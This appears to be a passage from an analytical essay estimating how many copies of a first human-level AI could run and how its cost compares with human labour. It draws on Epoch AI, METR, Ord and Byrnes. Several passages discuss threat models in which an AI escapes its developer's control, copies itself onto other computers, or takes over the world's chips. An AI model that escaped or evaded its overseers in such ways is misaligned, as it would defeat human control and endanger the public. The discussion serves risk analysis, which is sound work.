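A later estimate from Epoch AI needs less guesswork, because it concerns a real company and a model already in use. Epoch estimated that OpenAI could run about seven million "digital workers" with GPT-5 in 2025, on the tasks that GPT-5 could do. The 90% interval was 400,000 to around 300 million.

The calculation starts with the number of tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. From press reports, the institute estimated that the company had chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At realistic efficiency, these could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. Each GPT-5 token takes between 100 billion and 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, the institute also made an estimate from usage. It assumed about four billion ChatGPT messages a day at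 an average of 4,000 tokens, plus a quarter more for business customers, which gave 20 trillion tokens. It combined the two estimates and settled on about 19 trillion.

The second part is the number of tokens that equal a day of human work. If that number is 240,000, which matches the speed of human thought, OpenAI could match about 80 million people. But GPT-5 gets less done with each token than a person does. On METR's software tasks, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could match between 2.4 million and 24 million people. The median of seven million combines the two measures.

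METR's tasks also give a rough value for capabilities per token. If GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens where a person needs 240,000, each of its tokens is worth between 0.03 and 0.3 of a human token. This estimate applies to software tasks that GPT-5 could complete. The value would presumably be lower on harder work, and it would be zero on work that GPT-5 could not do at all.

Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's, and got only about 100,000 workers. This is a seventieth of its main estimate and falls below the 90% interval. Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level system will need compared with a brain, so the interval may be too narrow.

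### Estimates and figures from 2026

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) extends this kind of estimate to the whole world. It estimates 6.8 million digital employees based on the number of chips, 8 million based on what customers spend on AI models, and 15.4 million based on the available electricity. The inputs deserve caution because 01.me is a personal blog. The chip estimate assumes that six million H200s, a later Nvidia chip, are in use, that 60% of them run models, and that every eight of those support 15 employees.

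By the blog author's estimate, all the world's chips could run only about as many workers in 2026 as Epoch AI thought OpenAI alone could run a year earlier. This is again mainly because the blog's author assumes that a day's work takes more tokens. He or she gives each digital employee about 100 tokens per second, or nearly three million in an eight-hour day, which is twelve times the 240,000 that Epoch AI used for a thinking person. With Epoch AI's figure, the same chips would support about 80 million workers.

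In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to a company figure reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's total may be higher if agents also run on other platforms. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave the company-wide figure as "over 30,000".

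These 30,000 agents are not human-level systems. Anthropic found that Claude did not work with full autonomy in any part of the company's research that it measured, and people supervised even the work that Claude led. The agents' speed is also uncertain. Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average. Still, the company found it worthwhile to run tens of thousands of agents at once on its own research while also serving paying customers.

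### Whether the chips would be free

All of these estimates assume the developer has spare chips when it finishes training. In 2026, AI companies seem to have very few. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers complained about usage limits and blocked tools. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

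A developer with a new human-level system would therefore have to take chips from existing customers or from the training of its next model. Stewart Hunter and Taylor cite research suggesting that companies do best when they split their computing about evenly between training models and running them, so a developer that stopped training could roughly double the number of copies. Even in a shortage so severe that OpenAI could spare only a tenth of the chips that ran its models in 2025, the estimate would still be 700,000 copies, down from seven million.

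Whether the developer switched its training chips to running copies would depend on what the copies earned. A system that cost much less than its work was worth would displace most other uses of the developer's chips. The developer might also rent chips from other companies, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes has objected that estimates based only on the developer's own chips are too low for this reason. The leading laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI computing in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a system that ran at a loss would have to compete for chips with products that made money. A developer may have good reasons to run far fewer copies than its training chips would allow.

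### How much inference scaling would reduce the number

If the first human-level system were like GPT-5 but needed a hundred times as many tokens for each task, an increase of the kind Ord considers, OpenAI's 2025 chips could run 70,000 copies instead of seven million. With a ten-thousandfold increase, they could run only 700. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, so the AI workforce would then be smaller than those companies' combined staff.

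The institute's estimate of the number of copies depends most on the number of tokens in a day's work. Its range for that input, from 240,000 to 8 million, changes the estimate by a factor of 33, and inference scaling could multiply the number of tokens by a further 100 or 10,000. The ranges for how efficiently OpenAI uses its chips, from 5% to 30%, and for the computing needed per token each change the estimate by a factor of six. The range for the number of chips OpenAI has, from 800,000 to 1.4 million, changes it by less than a factor of two.

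The number of chips matters more if human-level AI is several years away. The table shows the same calculation with the projections for 2030, assuming that each token takes as much computing as a GPT-5 token and that developers use their chips equally well.

| Chips, in H100 equivalents | No extra tokens per task | 100 times as many tokens | 10,000 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (OpenAI's inference chips, 2025) | 7 million | 70,000 | 700 |
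| 20 million (low projection, 2030) | 290 million | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| 100 million (middle projection, 2030) | 1.5 billion | 15 million | 150,000 |

On the chips of 2025, a 700-fold increase in tokens would bring the number of copies below 10,000, while on the low projection for 2030 it would take an increase of about 29,000-fold. If the 2030 model also needed ten times as much computing per token, all the numbers in the lower two rows would fall by a factor of ten. Even so, Ord's argument is much more likely to hold if the system arrives early, because each year of chip production adds to the number of copies that could run.

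More copies could also run if the system needed extra tokens for only some of its tasks. Stewart Hunter and Taylor expect a well-designed agent to think at length only when it has to. If only one task in ten needed a hundred times as many tokens, the chips OpenAI had in 2025 could run about 640,000 copies. Copies would be rare only if the system needed the extra tokens for much of its ordinary work, or an extreme number of them for the hardest part.

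Whether the system is rare also depends on what its copies do. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, and 70,000 copies spread across their jobs would hardly be noticeable, but in AI research they would outnumber the staff of the leading companies seven to one. Anthropic already had tens of thousands of less capable agents at work when METR examined its progress in late 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said it was hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI. A developer could therefore have more copies than people doing its research while the system was still too scarce for almost anyone else to use.

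## The case that the time would be wasted or do harm

Human-level AI might run in small numbers for a while without anyone using the time well. Steven Byrnes, the AI researcher who objected to counting only the developer's own chips, expects this. He gave his reasons in an online exchange with Will Taylor about the estimates in *Counting AGIs* (2024), by Stewart Hunter and Taylor.

Byrnes accepted that a first system might run only on its developer's chips for some time. He thought this would last only while four conditions held:

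1. The system does not escape its developer's control and copy itself onto other computers.
2. Nobody leaks or steals the code and weights.
3. No other company builds an equivalent system.
4. The developer does not yet have the money, or the signed contracts, to rent most of the world's chips.

He expected them to hold for a few months at best. His fullest argument was about money. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn more from the same computing than any other customer could. It could outbid everyone for rented chips and rent more with the profits. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whoever won.

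Taylor replied that long-term contracts would tie up some of the world's chips, though he didn't know how much this would slow the developer down. Another reader added that the revenue would arrive only as fast as customers decided to buy the AI's work. Both points are sound, but the length of the delay is unknown. That reader also conceded that even a small share of the world's chips could enormously increase the number of copies.

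Taylor expected only a few companies to be near the front, so counting them all would double or triple the number of copies. If one company could run 10,000 copies, three could run 30,000, which is still very few. But rivals also affect how long the period lasts, because a careful company can't prolong it alone. Taylor thought, plausibly, that a system barely at human level would be less likely to escape than a far more capable one, but he had no answer to leaks and theft.

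### Five ways for AI to stay at human level

Stewart Hunter and Taylor's main reason for expecting a long period was what they call an "AI coldsnap", in which AI reaches roughly human level and then stays there, perhaps for years. They suggest five possible causes:

- Progress reaches a plateau. The first systems might be 90 to 95% of the way to general ability but unable to do frontier science, which they would need in order to improve themselves.
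- Governments impose a pause. Stewart Hunter and Taylor think this is most likely at about human level, because such a system would alarm leaders who had paid little attention to weaker ones.
- The supply of new chips collapses, for example because of a war between China and Taiwan.
- Developers abstain from going further. Some had published commitments to delay a model if its abilities arrived before the matching safeguards.
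- The next model takes a long time to train. A training run might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and last for months.

Byrnes objected that these scenarios concern how long AI would stay at human level, whereas he was asking how long it would run only on its developer's chips. The developer could still rent chips all over the world during a plateau, and could still use existing chips if the supply of new ones collapsed. He thought a war might make matters worse, because rival countries would be keener to steal the system and governments would be less cautious. He gave abstention more credit, but expected it to hold off less careful companies for only a few months.

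Byrnes is right about most of the combinations. The table compares each scenario with his four conditions.

| Scenario | Would it prevent escape? | Would it prevent leaks and theft? | Would it stop rivals building an equivalent? | Would it stop the developer renting more chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Helps a little | No | No | No |
| Government pause | Helps a little | No | Yes, if it covers every leading company | Only if it limits use as well as training |
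| Supply collapse | No | No, and war could encourage theft | Slows rivals that need new chips | No |
| Abstention | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, though rivals may need a few months | Yes, while the developer holds back |
| Long training runs | Helps a little | No | Slows rivals that have yet to train | No |

Taylor agreed with Byrnes that long training runs would not prevent reinvention, but he may have conceded too much, because a rival that had not yet trained its own human-level model would also need months to do so. Of the five scenarios, only a government pause could both hold back rivals and stop the developer from expanding, and whether it did both would depend on how officials wrote the rules.

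A coldsnap could still be valuable even if the system did not stay rare. If progress stopped at human level while tens of millions of copies ran on rented chips, safety researchers would have years to study a system that was not getting more capable. But the economy would be changing too, so governments would be making rules during the upheaval rather than before it.

### How high running costs affect Byrnes's argument

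Byrnes assumes in his argument about renting chips that each copy of the AI earns more than it costs. In the case Ord considers, each copy would lose money on ordinary work, so renting more chips would increase the developer's losses. The developer could outbid other customers for chips only to do the few jobs worth more than the system's hourly cost, and the rapid growth Byrnes describes would not begin until that cost fell.

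High running costs would also limit what an escaped or leaked system could do. The blog 01.me estimated that the world's chips could support about 6.8 million digital employees in 2026. If each copy of a human-level system needed a hundred times as many tokens as one of those employees, even a system that took over all those chips could run only about 68,000 copies. That many copies could be very dangerous, but they would be far too few to replace most workers.

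Byrnes does not expect the first system to be expensive. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly in an unprepared world. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and he cites the human brain as proof that this is possible. In the exchange with Taylor, he guessed that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of the figure Stewart Hunter and Taylor used. His figure would raise their brain-based estimate of the number of copies tenfold, to more than 200 million.

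If Byrnes is right about the kind of AI that will reach human level first, there will be no expensive early period to use or waste. He acknowledged that he and Taylor were talking about different things, since Taylor assumed the first system would be a language model. If a language model reached human level through very heavy inference, Byrnes's condition about money would be much easier to meet than he suggests.

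### Whether anything done in the time would last

Byrnes also argued that the length of the period matters only if something done in it changes what comes afterwards. He expected the developer to have its AI beat benchmarks, do scientific research and make money, and he expected many serious meetings within the company and with government officials. But he did not think any of this would make the world able to withstand a later AI that escaped human control, even if the developer had millions of obedient copies of its own AI.

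Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that such a defense would be very hard. Attackers may have an advantage over defenders, whose resources are limited, and people may not trust a well-behaved AI enough to give it the powers it would need. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, which left extreme measures such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

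If millions of cooperative copies could not protect the world, a few thousand expensive ones couldn't either. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the first system will itself protect the world. It matters less for Ord's argument, which relies on human researchers studying the system and on leaders seeing what it can do.

Byrnes also sets a very high standard. The time would not be wasted if researchers used it to find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, or if a legislature used it to require tests before release. Either could lower the risk from the next system, even if it didn't make the world safe from every later one. Stewart Hunter and Taylor's view that governments are most likely to act at around human level gives some reason to think the serious meetings could lead to action. Byrnes's prediction is a judgement about how companies and officials behave, and he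 offered little evidence for it in the exchange.

### Whether the system would make itself cheap

Another reader of *Counting AGIs* agreed that the first human-level system might be a collection of inefficient tricks that used an absurd amount of computing, but expected the inefficiency to last only hours or days. If the system used far more computing than a human brain, there would be many easy savings, and a system as able as a leading researcher could find them.

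The argument depends on some improvements being possible without retraining the underlying model, which takes months. Developers can quickly and cheaply test changes to the *scaffolding*, the software that determines how to call the model, what to show it and when to stop. For example, if a system used 90% of its tokens on failed attempts, a program that detected hopeless attempts at once could cut the cost almost tenfold without retraining.

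A third reader replied that AI companies already have researchers of this quality, such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and that nobody has seen progress jump within days because of him. This reader guessed that a system equal to one Einstein might make an existing laboratory about 1.2 times as fast, with the gains building gradually.

That reply is convincing if the developer can run only a few copies, but it becomes weaker as the number grows. If each task took a hundred times as many tokens, OpenAI's 2025 chips could still run more copies than the leading AI companies have staff. With a ten-thousandfold increase, they could run far fewer, and the comparison with a few extra researchers would be much closer.

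Even with many copies of the system working on it, a few days seems too short for a large fall in cost. The developer's engineers would probably have made the easiest savings already, because high running costs would have slowed their own work. The developer would also have to check that each change didn't make the system's work worse. If a long task took the system two days, ten successive rounds of testing on such tasks would take at least 20 days. The copies would also compete with other experiments for chips. A large saving within months seems more plausible, and it would still leave very little time for new laws.

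### How the period could do harm

An expensive first system could leave governments worse prepared if it reassured them. Suppose a company shows a minister a system that takes two days and $20,000 to write a legal opinion. A lawyer at $300 an hour could write an equally good one in a day for $2,400. The minister might reasonably conclude that AI was no threat to lawyers' jobs and that new rules could wait. If the price then fell tenfold, the system would be cheaper than the lawyer, and the government would have no rules ready.

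Economic figures would not correct the mistake. Stewart Hunter and Taylor point out that if only a few copies could run, the world would look almost the same just after human-level AI arrived as before. But they also think that people without technical knowledge would easily recognise such a system as dangerous, and that it would refute claims that AI will never be able to do some particular task. The minister's reaction would therefore depend on whether the legal opinion's quality or its price made the stronger impression. A company could reduce the danger by showing how much the same work had cost a year earlier.

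Reassurance would do the most harm if AI's ability then rose very suddenly. Byrnes recounts in *Foom & Doom 1* that writers a decade or two ago often described a system going from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. In that case, officials waiting for a more impressive demonstration might see it too late to act.

Existing rules could add to the false sense of security. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act depend on the computing used to train a model, even though developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing when it runs. The paper reports a growing view that such thresholds are still useful as a first check but aren't enough on their own. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the EU threshold as 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 10²⁴ would fall below it however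 much inference improved its performance. A regulator who relied on the threshold alone could therefore overlook a human-level system.

Officials might also never see the system. A developer that could run only a few copies might gain more from using them for its own research, or to produce training data for a cheaper successor, than from selling their work. Ord warns that when companies use their strongest models only internally, outsiders can't tell whether progress is speeding up or whether emergency measures are needed, and the eventual release comes as a bigger shock. He therefore favours rules requiring companies to disclose what their models can do.

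Secrecy is the most serious of these dangers for Ord's argument, which depends on people outside the company seeing the system. A company that kept its system secret would give up far less revenue if the system were expensive to run than if it were cheap.

Showing the system to the world can also do harm. Taylor thought the arrival of human-level AI might make other companies take the risks seriously, but was perhaps more likely to show them a profitable path and speed them up. A rival that had doubted human-level AI was possible would now know it was, and could concentrate on building a cheaper version. A company could avoid some of this by demonstrating the system to officials in private, but the public and most independent researchers would then learn nothing from it.

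## Whether the best AI systems cost more than the people they would replace

A high initial cost gives time for safety research and regulation only if the first human-level system costs more than people, or needs more chips than exist. That system doesn't exist yet, so the evidence comes from models already on sale. On tasks they can do reliably, these models usually cost far less than people. On tasks near the limit of their abilities, the costs are much closer, and a system that had only just reached human level would do some of its work near that limit.

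### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

Ord asked METR what its tests had cost, but the totals were a poor guide because METR runs each model until extra spending stops helping, and often well past that point. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its tests of GPT-5. The horizontal axis shows spending per task, and the vertical axis shows the length of task that a model completes half the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

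On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. A one-hour task for $10 and an eight-hour task for $80 are on the same line, because both cost $10 an hour. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. People roughly follow the line for $120 an hour, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. A model's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

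For each model, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that still touched the curve, and he calls the point where they touch the *sweet spot*. Below it, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can do, and above it the return is smaller. He also marked a *saturation point*, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so spending 10% more lengthens the task by only 1%. Ord admits the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

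At their sweet spots, all the models cost less than a human engineer, from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply beyond those points. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its curve levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much (roughly $240 instead of $10). At its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a human engineer.

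Ord also found that models able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. If that pattern continued, AI would be able to do a task, as measured by METR's time horizons, before companies could afford to use it for that task. In the essay he called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, he called it weak evidence of a noisy trend.

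The cautious description fits the data better. The two models closest to human cost, o3 and GPT-5, were also the two whose prices METR estimated from those of the older o1. If the true prices were a quarter of those estimates, GPT-5 would cost $30 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 about $88 at its limit, both less than the engineer costs.

Ord wanted someone to check those prices and repeat the analysis with a larger, more representative set of models. Some of the curves also jumped at the end because certain models gave their answers only at the last moment, and he had no good way to correct for this. He also hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated trend lines. His charts compare cost with task length, so they don't directly show that costs rose over time.

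His method may also overstate the cost of a typical task. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches with a given spending limit per task, and successes on longer tasks help to raise that horizon. For example, a model might spend $4 on a typical two-hour task but reach its two-hour horizon only because it also completes some eight-hour tasks at $40 each. The limit would then have to be $40. Dividing that by two hours gives $20 an hour, ten times the $2 an hour that the two-hour tasks cost.

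### Larger tasks and a larger share of human cost

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, gives two reasons why AI costs can rise. A model may be doing a larger job, for which a person would also charge more, or its cost may rise as a share of what a person would charge for the same job. Greenblatt counts only the second as inference scaling, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

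His chart plots budget against time horizon, much like METR's. He made up the data to illustrate the pattern he expects, so the chart isn't evidence about real models. The line for people is straight, because twice the money buys a task twice as long. The curve for an AI model starts with about the same slope at a lower cost, then flattens. A better model's curve lies further to the left and stays straight for longer.

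In a second version of the chart, the horizontal axis shows the AI's cost as a share of the human cost. The curves for new models move straight up if the models complete longer tasks for the same share, and to the right if doing so takes a larger share.

For example, suppose a model does a one-hour job for $6, while an engineer charges $120. The model costs 5% as much as the engineer. Its successor does an eight-hour job for $48, while the engineer charges $960. The cost per job has risen eightfold, but it is still 5% of what the engineer charges. If the successor could only do a two-hour job for $48, for which the engineer charges $240, it would cost 20% as much as the engineer.

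Gains that quadruple AI's cost as a share of the engineer's can't continue for long, because two more generations would raise that share from 20% to 80% and then to 320%. Gains that keep the share constant could continue indefinitely without making AI more expensive than people. If developers reach human level that way, the first human-level system will be cheap.

Ord's hourly cost and Greenblatt's share measure nearly the same thing, since dividing the hourly cost by the wage gives the share. Ord had noted that if task lengths and total costs both tripled every year, AI would stay at the same multiple of human cost. They differ on what happened. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant, low share, with some exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He offered no measurements to support this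 judgement.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Greenblatt that harder tasks often take more steps. It adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, before the price of the same ability fell.

### What 2026 models cost on long tasks

The models in Ord's analysis date from 2024 and 2025. Their successors do routine office work so cheaply that cost is hardly an obstacle. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Including the money spent on failures, each success cost 12.7 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.5 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both less than a minute's pay for a clerk on $30 an hour.

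Companies also need systems that succeed every time, and measuring cost by that standard narrows the gap between the two models. Opus 5 cost 3.6 times as much per success as the older GPT-5.4, but only about twice as much per task solved in all 20 trials ($13.30 against $6.80). These amounts are each model's spending on the whole test divided by the number of tasks it solved every time, so they are not the price of one reliable job.

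Longer technical work costs much more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested models on long jobs done by typing commands into a computer. The average attempt took 89 minutes and cost $10.80, but most attempts failed. MiniMax M3, for example, cost roughly $6 per attempt and passed 6.5% of the time, or about $92 per success.

A new version of the test came out in October. The table compares some of its results with those of *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested models on long AI research and development tasks in June and July. The last column shows how long Ord's engineer, at $120 an hour, would work for the same money.

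| Test | Model | Cost | Equivalent working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Scores* | GPT-5.5 | $16.50 per task | 8 minutes |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 per task | 45 minutes |
| New terminal test | Hunyuan hy4 | $19 per solved task | 10 minutes |
| New terminal test | GPT-6 Astra | $838 per solved task | 7 hours |

The best available result can cost much more than the second best. In the research tasks, Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 (0.790 against 0.772) but cost more than five times as much.

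Most of Astra's $838 per solved task went to tasks it failed to solve. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), it spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each task it didn't. Together, the three figures imply that it solved a little under half of the tasks. A solution found in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 for one found in the first. A buyer who stopped every run after an hour would pay much less per solution but would lose the solutions that took longer.

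The cost per solved task doesn't account for how hard the tasks were, so a weak model that solves only the easiest ones can look very cheap. Hunyuan hy4's low price therefore doesn't show that it can substitute for Astra.

### Failed attempts and the cost of checking

METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, uses the term *cost-of-pass* for the average cost per success, and Astra's $838 is a figure of this kind. It leaves out the cost of checking each attempt, which an employer must also pay. If a model tries each job first and a person takes over when it fails, the expected cost of a job is:

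*a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Using the model saves money only if *a* + *k* is less than *ph*, where *a* is the cost of the attempt, *k* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that the model succeeds, and *h* what a person would charge for the job. At METR's 50% time horizon, *p* is one half, so the attempt and the check together must cost less than half the person's fee. By this standard, GPT-5 at $120 an hour on two-hour tasks was too expensive, even though its hourly cost was the same as the engineer's.

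By the formula, if checking were free, Astra would be worth trying only on jobs that cost more than $838 when done by a person, or about seven hours of an engineer's time. If each check cost $100, the threshold would rise to about $1,050, or nearly nine hours. Astra would therefore waste money on jobs that take an engineer a morning, but it would save money on jobs that take several days if it could solve them as often as it solved the test tasks.

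The formula assumes that failed attempts do no damage and that a checker always recognises them. Where an undetected error would be very damaging, the last few percentage points of reliability can be worth more than all the earlier ones. METR similarly observes that going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%.

### Budgets at which people become cheaper

Hourly cost also depends on how much work the buyer wants done. METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an AI agent make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

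METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had AI agents work on the problem, which cost around $10,000 or more per run.

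GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when rechecked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts their improvements at about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's rate, people would have charged roughly $3,750 for a 1.5% improvement, which is less than the whole run cost. The early part of the run was still better value than human work, and the agents' expenditure horizons reached about $3,300.

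Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and more spending achieves little once they have found the easy ones. People improve more slowly at first but keep improving for longer. In Ord's chart, too, the AI curves flatten while the human line does not.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the agents' relative cost. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, while METR's figure for people covers only their labour. METR thought a more efficient set-up would lower costs without changing the horizons dramatically. It had also not tested the models that came out in the summer of 2026.

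A test that gives people and AI the same budget could miss an expensive human-level system. If a system could match an expert's work at ten times the expert's price, it would lose to the expert on any equal budget and seem less capable than it was. Anyone watching for the first human-level system would need to test what AI can do when it is allowed to cost much more than a person.

### Problems that nobody had solved

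Epoch AI tests models on unsolved mathematics, where they work at the limit of their ability and there is no human price for comparison. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

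In the official run, each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Of the five models, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours. Its whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the number of problems it solved to five. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved, because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. It failed every time on most of the other problems, over 172 attempts in total.

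At $120 an hour, $44,000 would pay for about nine weeks of full-time work. That looks cheap for a result Bloom thought worthy of a high-level journal, and mathematicians had worked on some problems of this kind for much longer than that. Having to write proofs in Lean also adds to Astra's costs. The proof of one earlier Erdős result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

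Astra solved some of the 68 problems for $44,000 each, but a buyer who needed a particular one solved could not rely on that price, because Astra failed on most of them however much Epoch AI spent. Other systems soon did better. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI had said in September that AI companies disclosed little about the methods behind such results, including how much computing they used. Outsiders may therefore know least about the costs of the most capable systems.

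### Who would pay more than the wage

Comparing a system's price with an average wage makes sense when an employer could hire an equally good person instead. For rare and valuable work, there may be no such person, or none who can finish in time. The buyer then compares the price with what the result is worth.

Suppose a fault stops a factory, which loses $50,000 for every hour it is shut. An engineer would take ten hours to find the fault and cost $1,500. An AI system would cost $50,000 for the same job, about 33 times as much. If the system found the fault in two hours, it would save eight hours of lost production, worth $400,000, so the owner would gladly pay for it. If it also took ten hours, the owner would have no reason to use it, however valuable the repair.

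A long project may also be worth more than its hours multiplied by a constant hourly wage. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubted that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. The reader interpreted an OpenAI blog post as arguing that the value of AI's work was rising exponentially along with its cost, and asked whether there was any evidence of how value changes with ability. In research, value could plausibly rise faster than project length, because half a result can be worth almost nothing even when the complete result is worth a great deal.

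AI companies might be among the most eager buyers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, or $7,000 and $3,250 per hour over a 2,000-hour year. Much of this revenue comes from chips and existing products, so an extra hour of work would add less than these figures. Still, these companies could justify paying well above the usual wage for work that sped up their next model.

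These buyers would let a developer earn money from its system before the system could compete for ordinary jobs. If 10,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours a year, cost $720 an hour to run and were rented out for $1,000 an hour, the developer would earn $5.6 billion a year after running costs. That could pay for more chips and for research into making the system cheaper. This growth would stop when the developer ran out of customers willing to pay so much, but it would start earlier than comparing the system's cost with average wages suggests.

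A shortage of chips could also make a system expensive even if it needed little computing. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), an economic model of a world with human-level AI, distinguishes work that AI could do from work worth giving to it. Computing is limited, so it goes to its most profitable uses. For example, if an hour of a paralegal's work takes 20 chip-hours at $2 each, the AI costs $40. If drug companies will pay $15 per chip-hour, the AI costs $300, and a law firm would be better off with the paralegal.

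Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. If each copy of a human-level system needed as much memory as a hundred of those agents, the same memory could run 330,000 to 1.7 million copies worldwide. That would be too few for widespread use, and their owners would presumably reserve them for the best-paid work.

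Employers can also divide a job between an AI and a person, which would make even a very expensive system useful in ordinary offices. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour for a 100-hour job, and an AI can do 90 of those hours for $5 each but the hardest ten cost $1,000 each. Giving the AI the whole job would cost $10,450, slightly more than the person's $10,000. Giving the AI the 90 easier hours and the person the other ten would cost $1,450. Some jobs are harder to divide, and handing work back and forth takes time. But where jobs can be divided, AI could take over most of the hours in a profession while a system able to do the whole job still cost more than a person.

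## How fast the price would fall, and whether use would then jump

If the first human-level system costs more than the people it could replace, it will stay rare until developers bring that cost down. How long this takes depends on the starting price and the speed of the fall. Let *k* be the system's starting hourly cost divided by the wage for the same work, and let *r* be the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years, the system costs *k* ÷ *r*^*t* times the wage. It reaches cost parity when that figure equals 1, so the wait in years is:

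*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *r*

For example, a system that starts at $1,000 an hour in a job that pays $100 an hour has a *k* of 10. If its cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the human wage after one year.

| Starting cost | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year | Cost falls 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the wage | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the wage | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

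If costs fell tenfold a year, a very high starting price would add only a few years. Each extra factor of ten in the price would add one year, so a system that started at a thousand times the human wage would cost the same as a human worker after three years.

If *k* is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, which means there is no wait. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of leading models at roughly 3% of human cost for tasks at their 50% time horizon, with no rise as the models improved. For a system to begin at ten times the human wage, cost relative to wages would have to rise from that 3% by a factor of more than 300.

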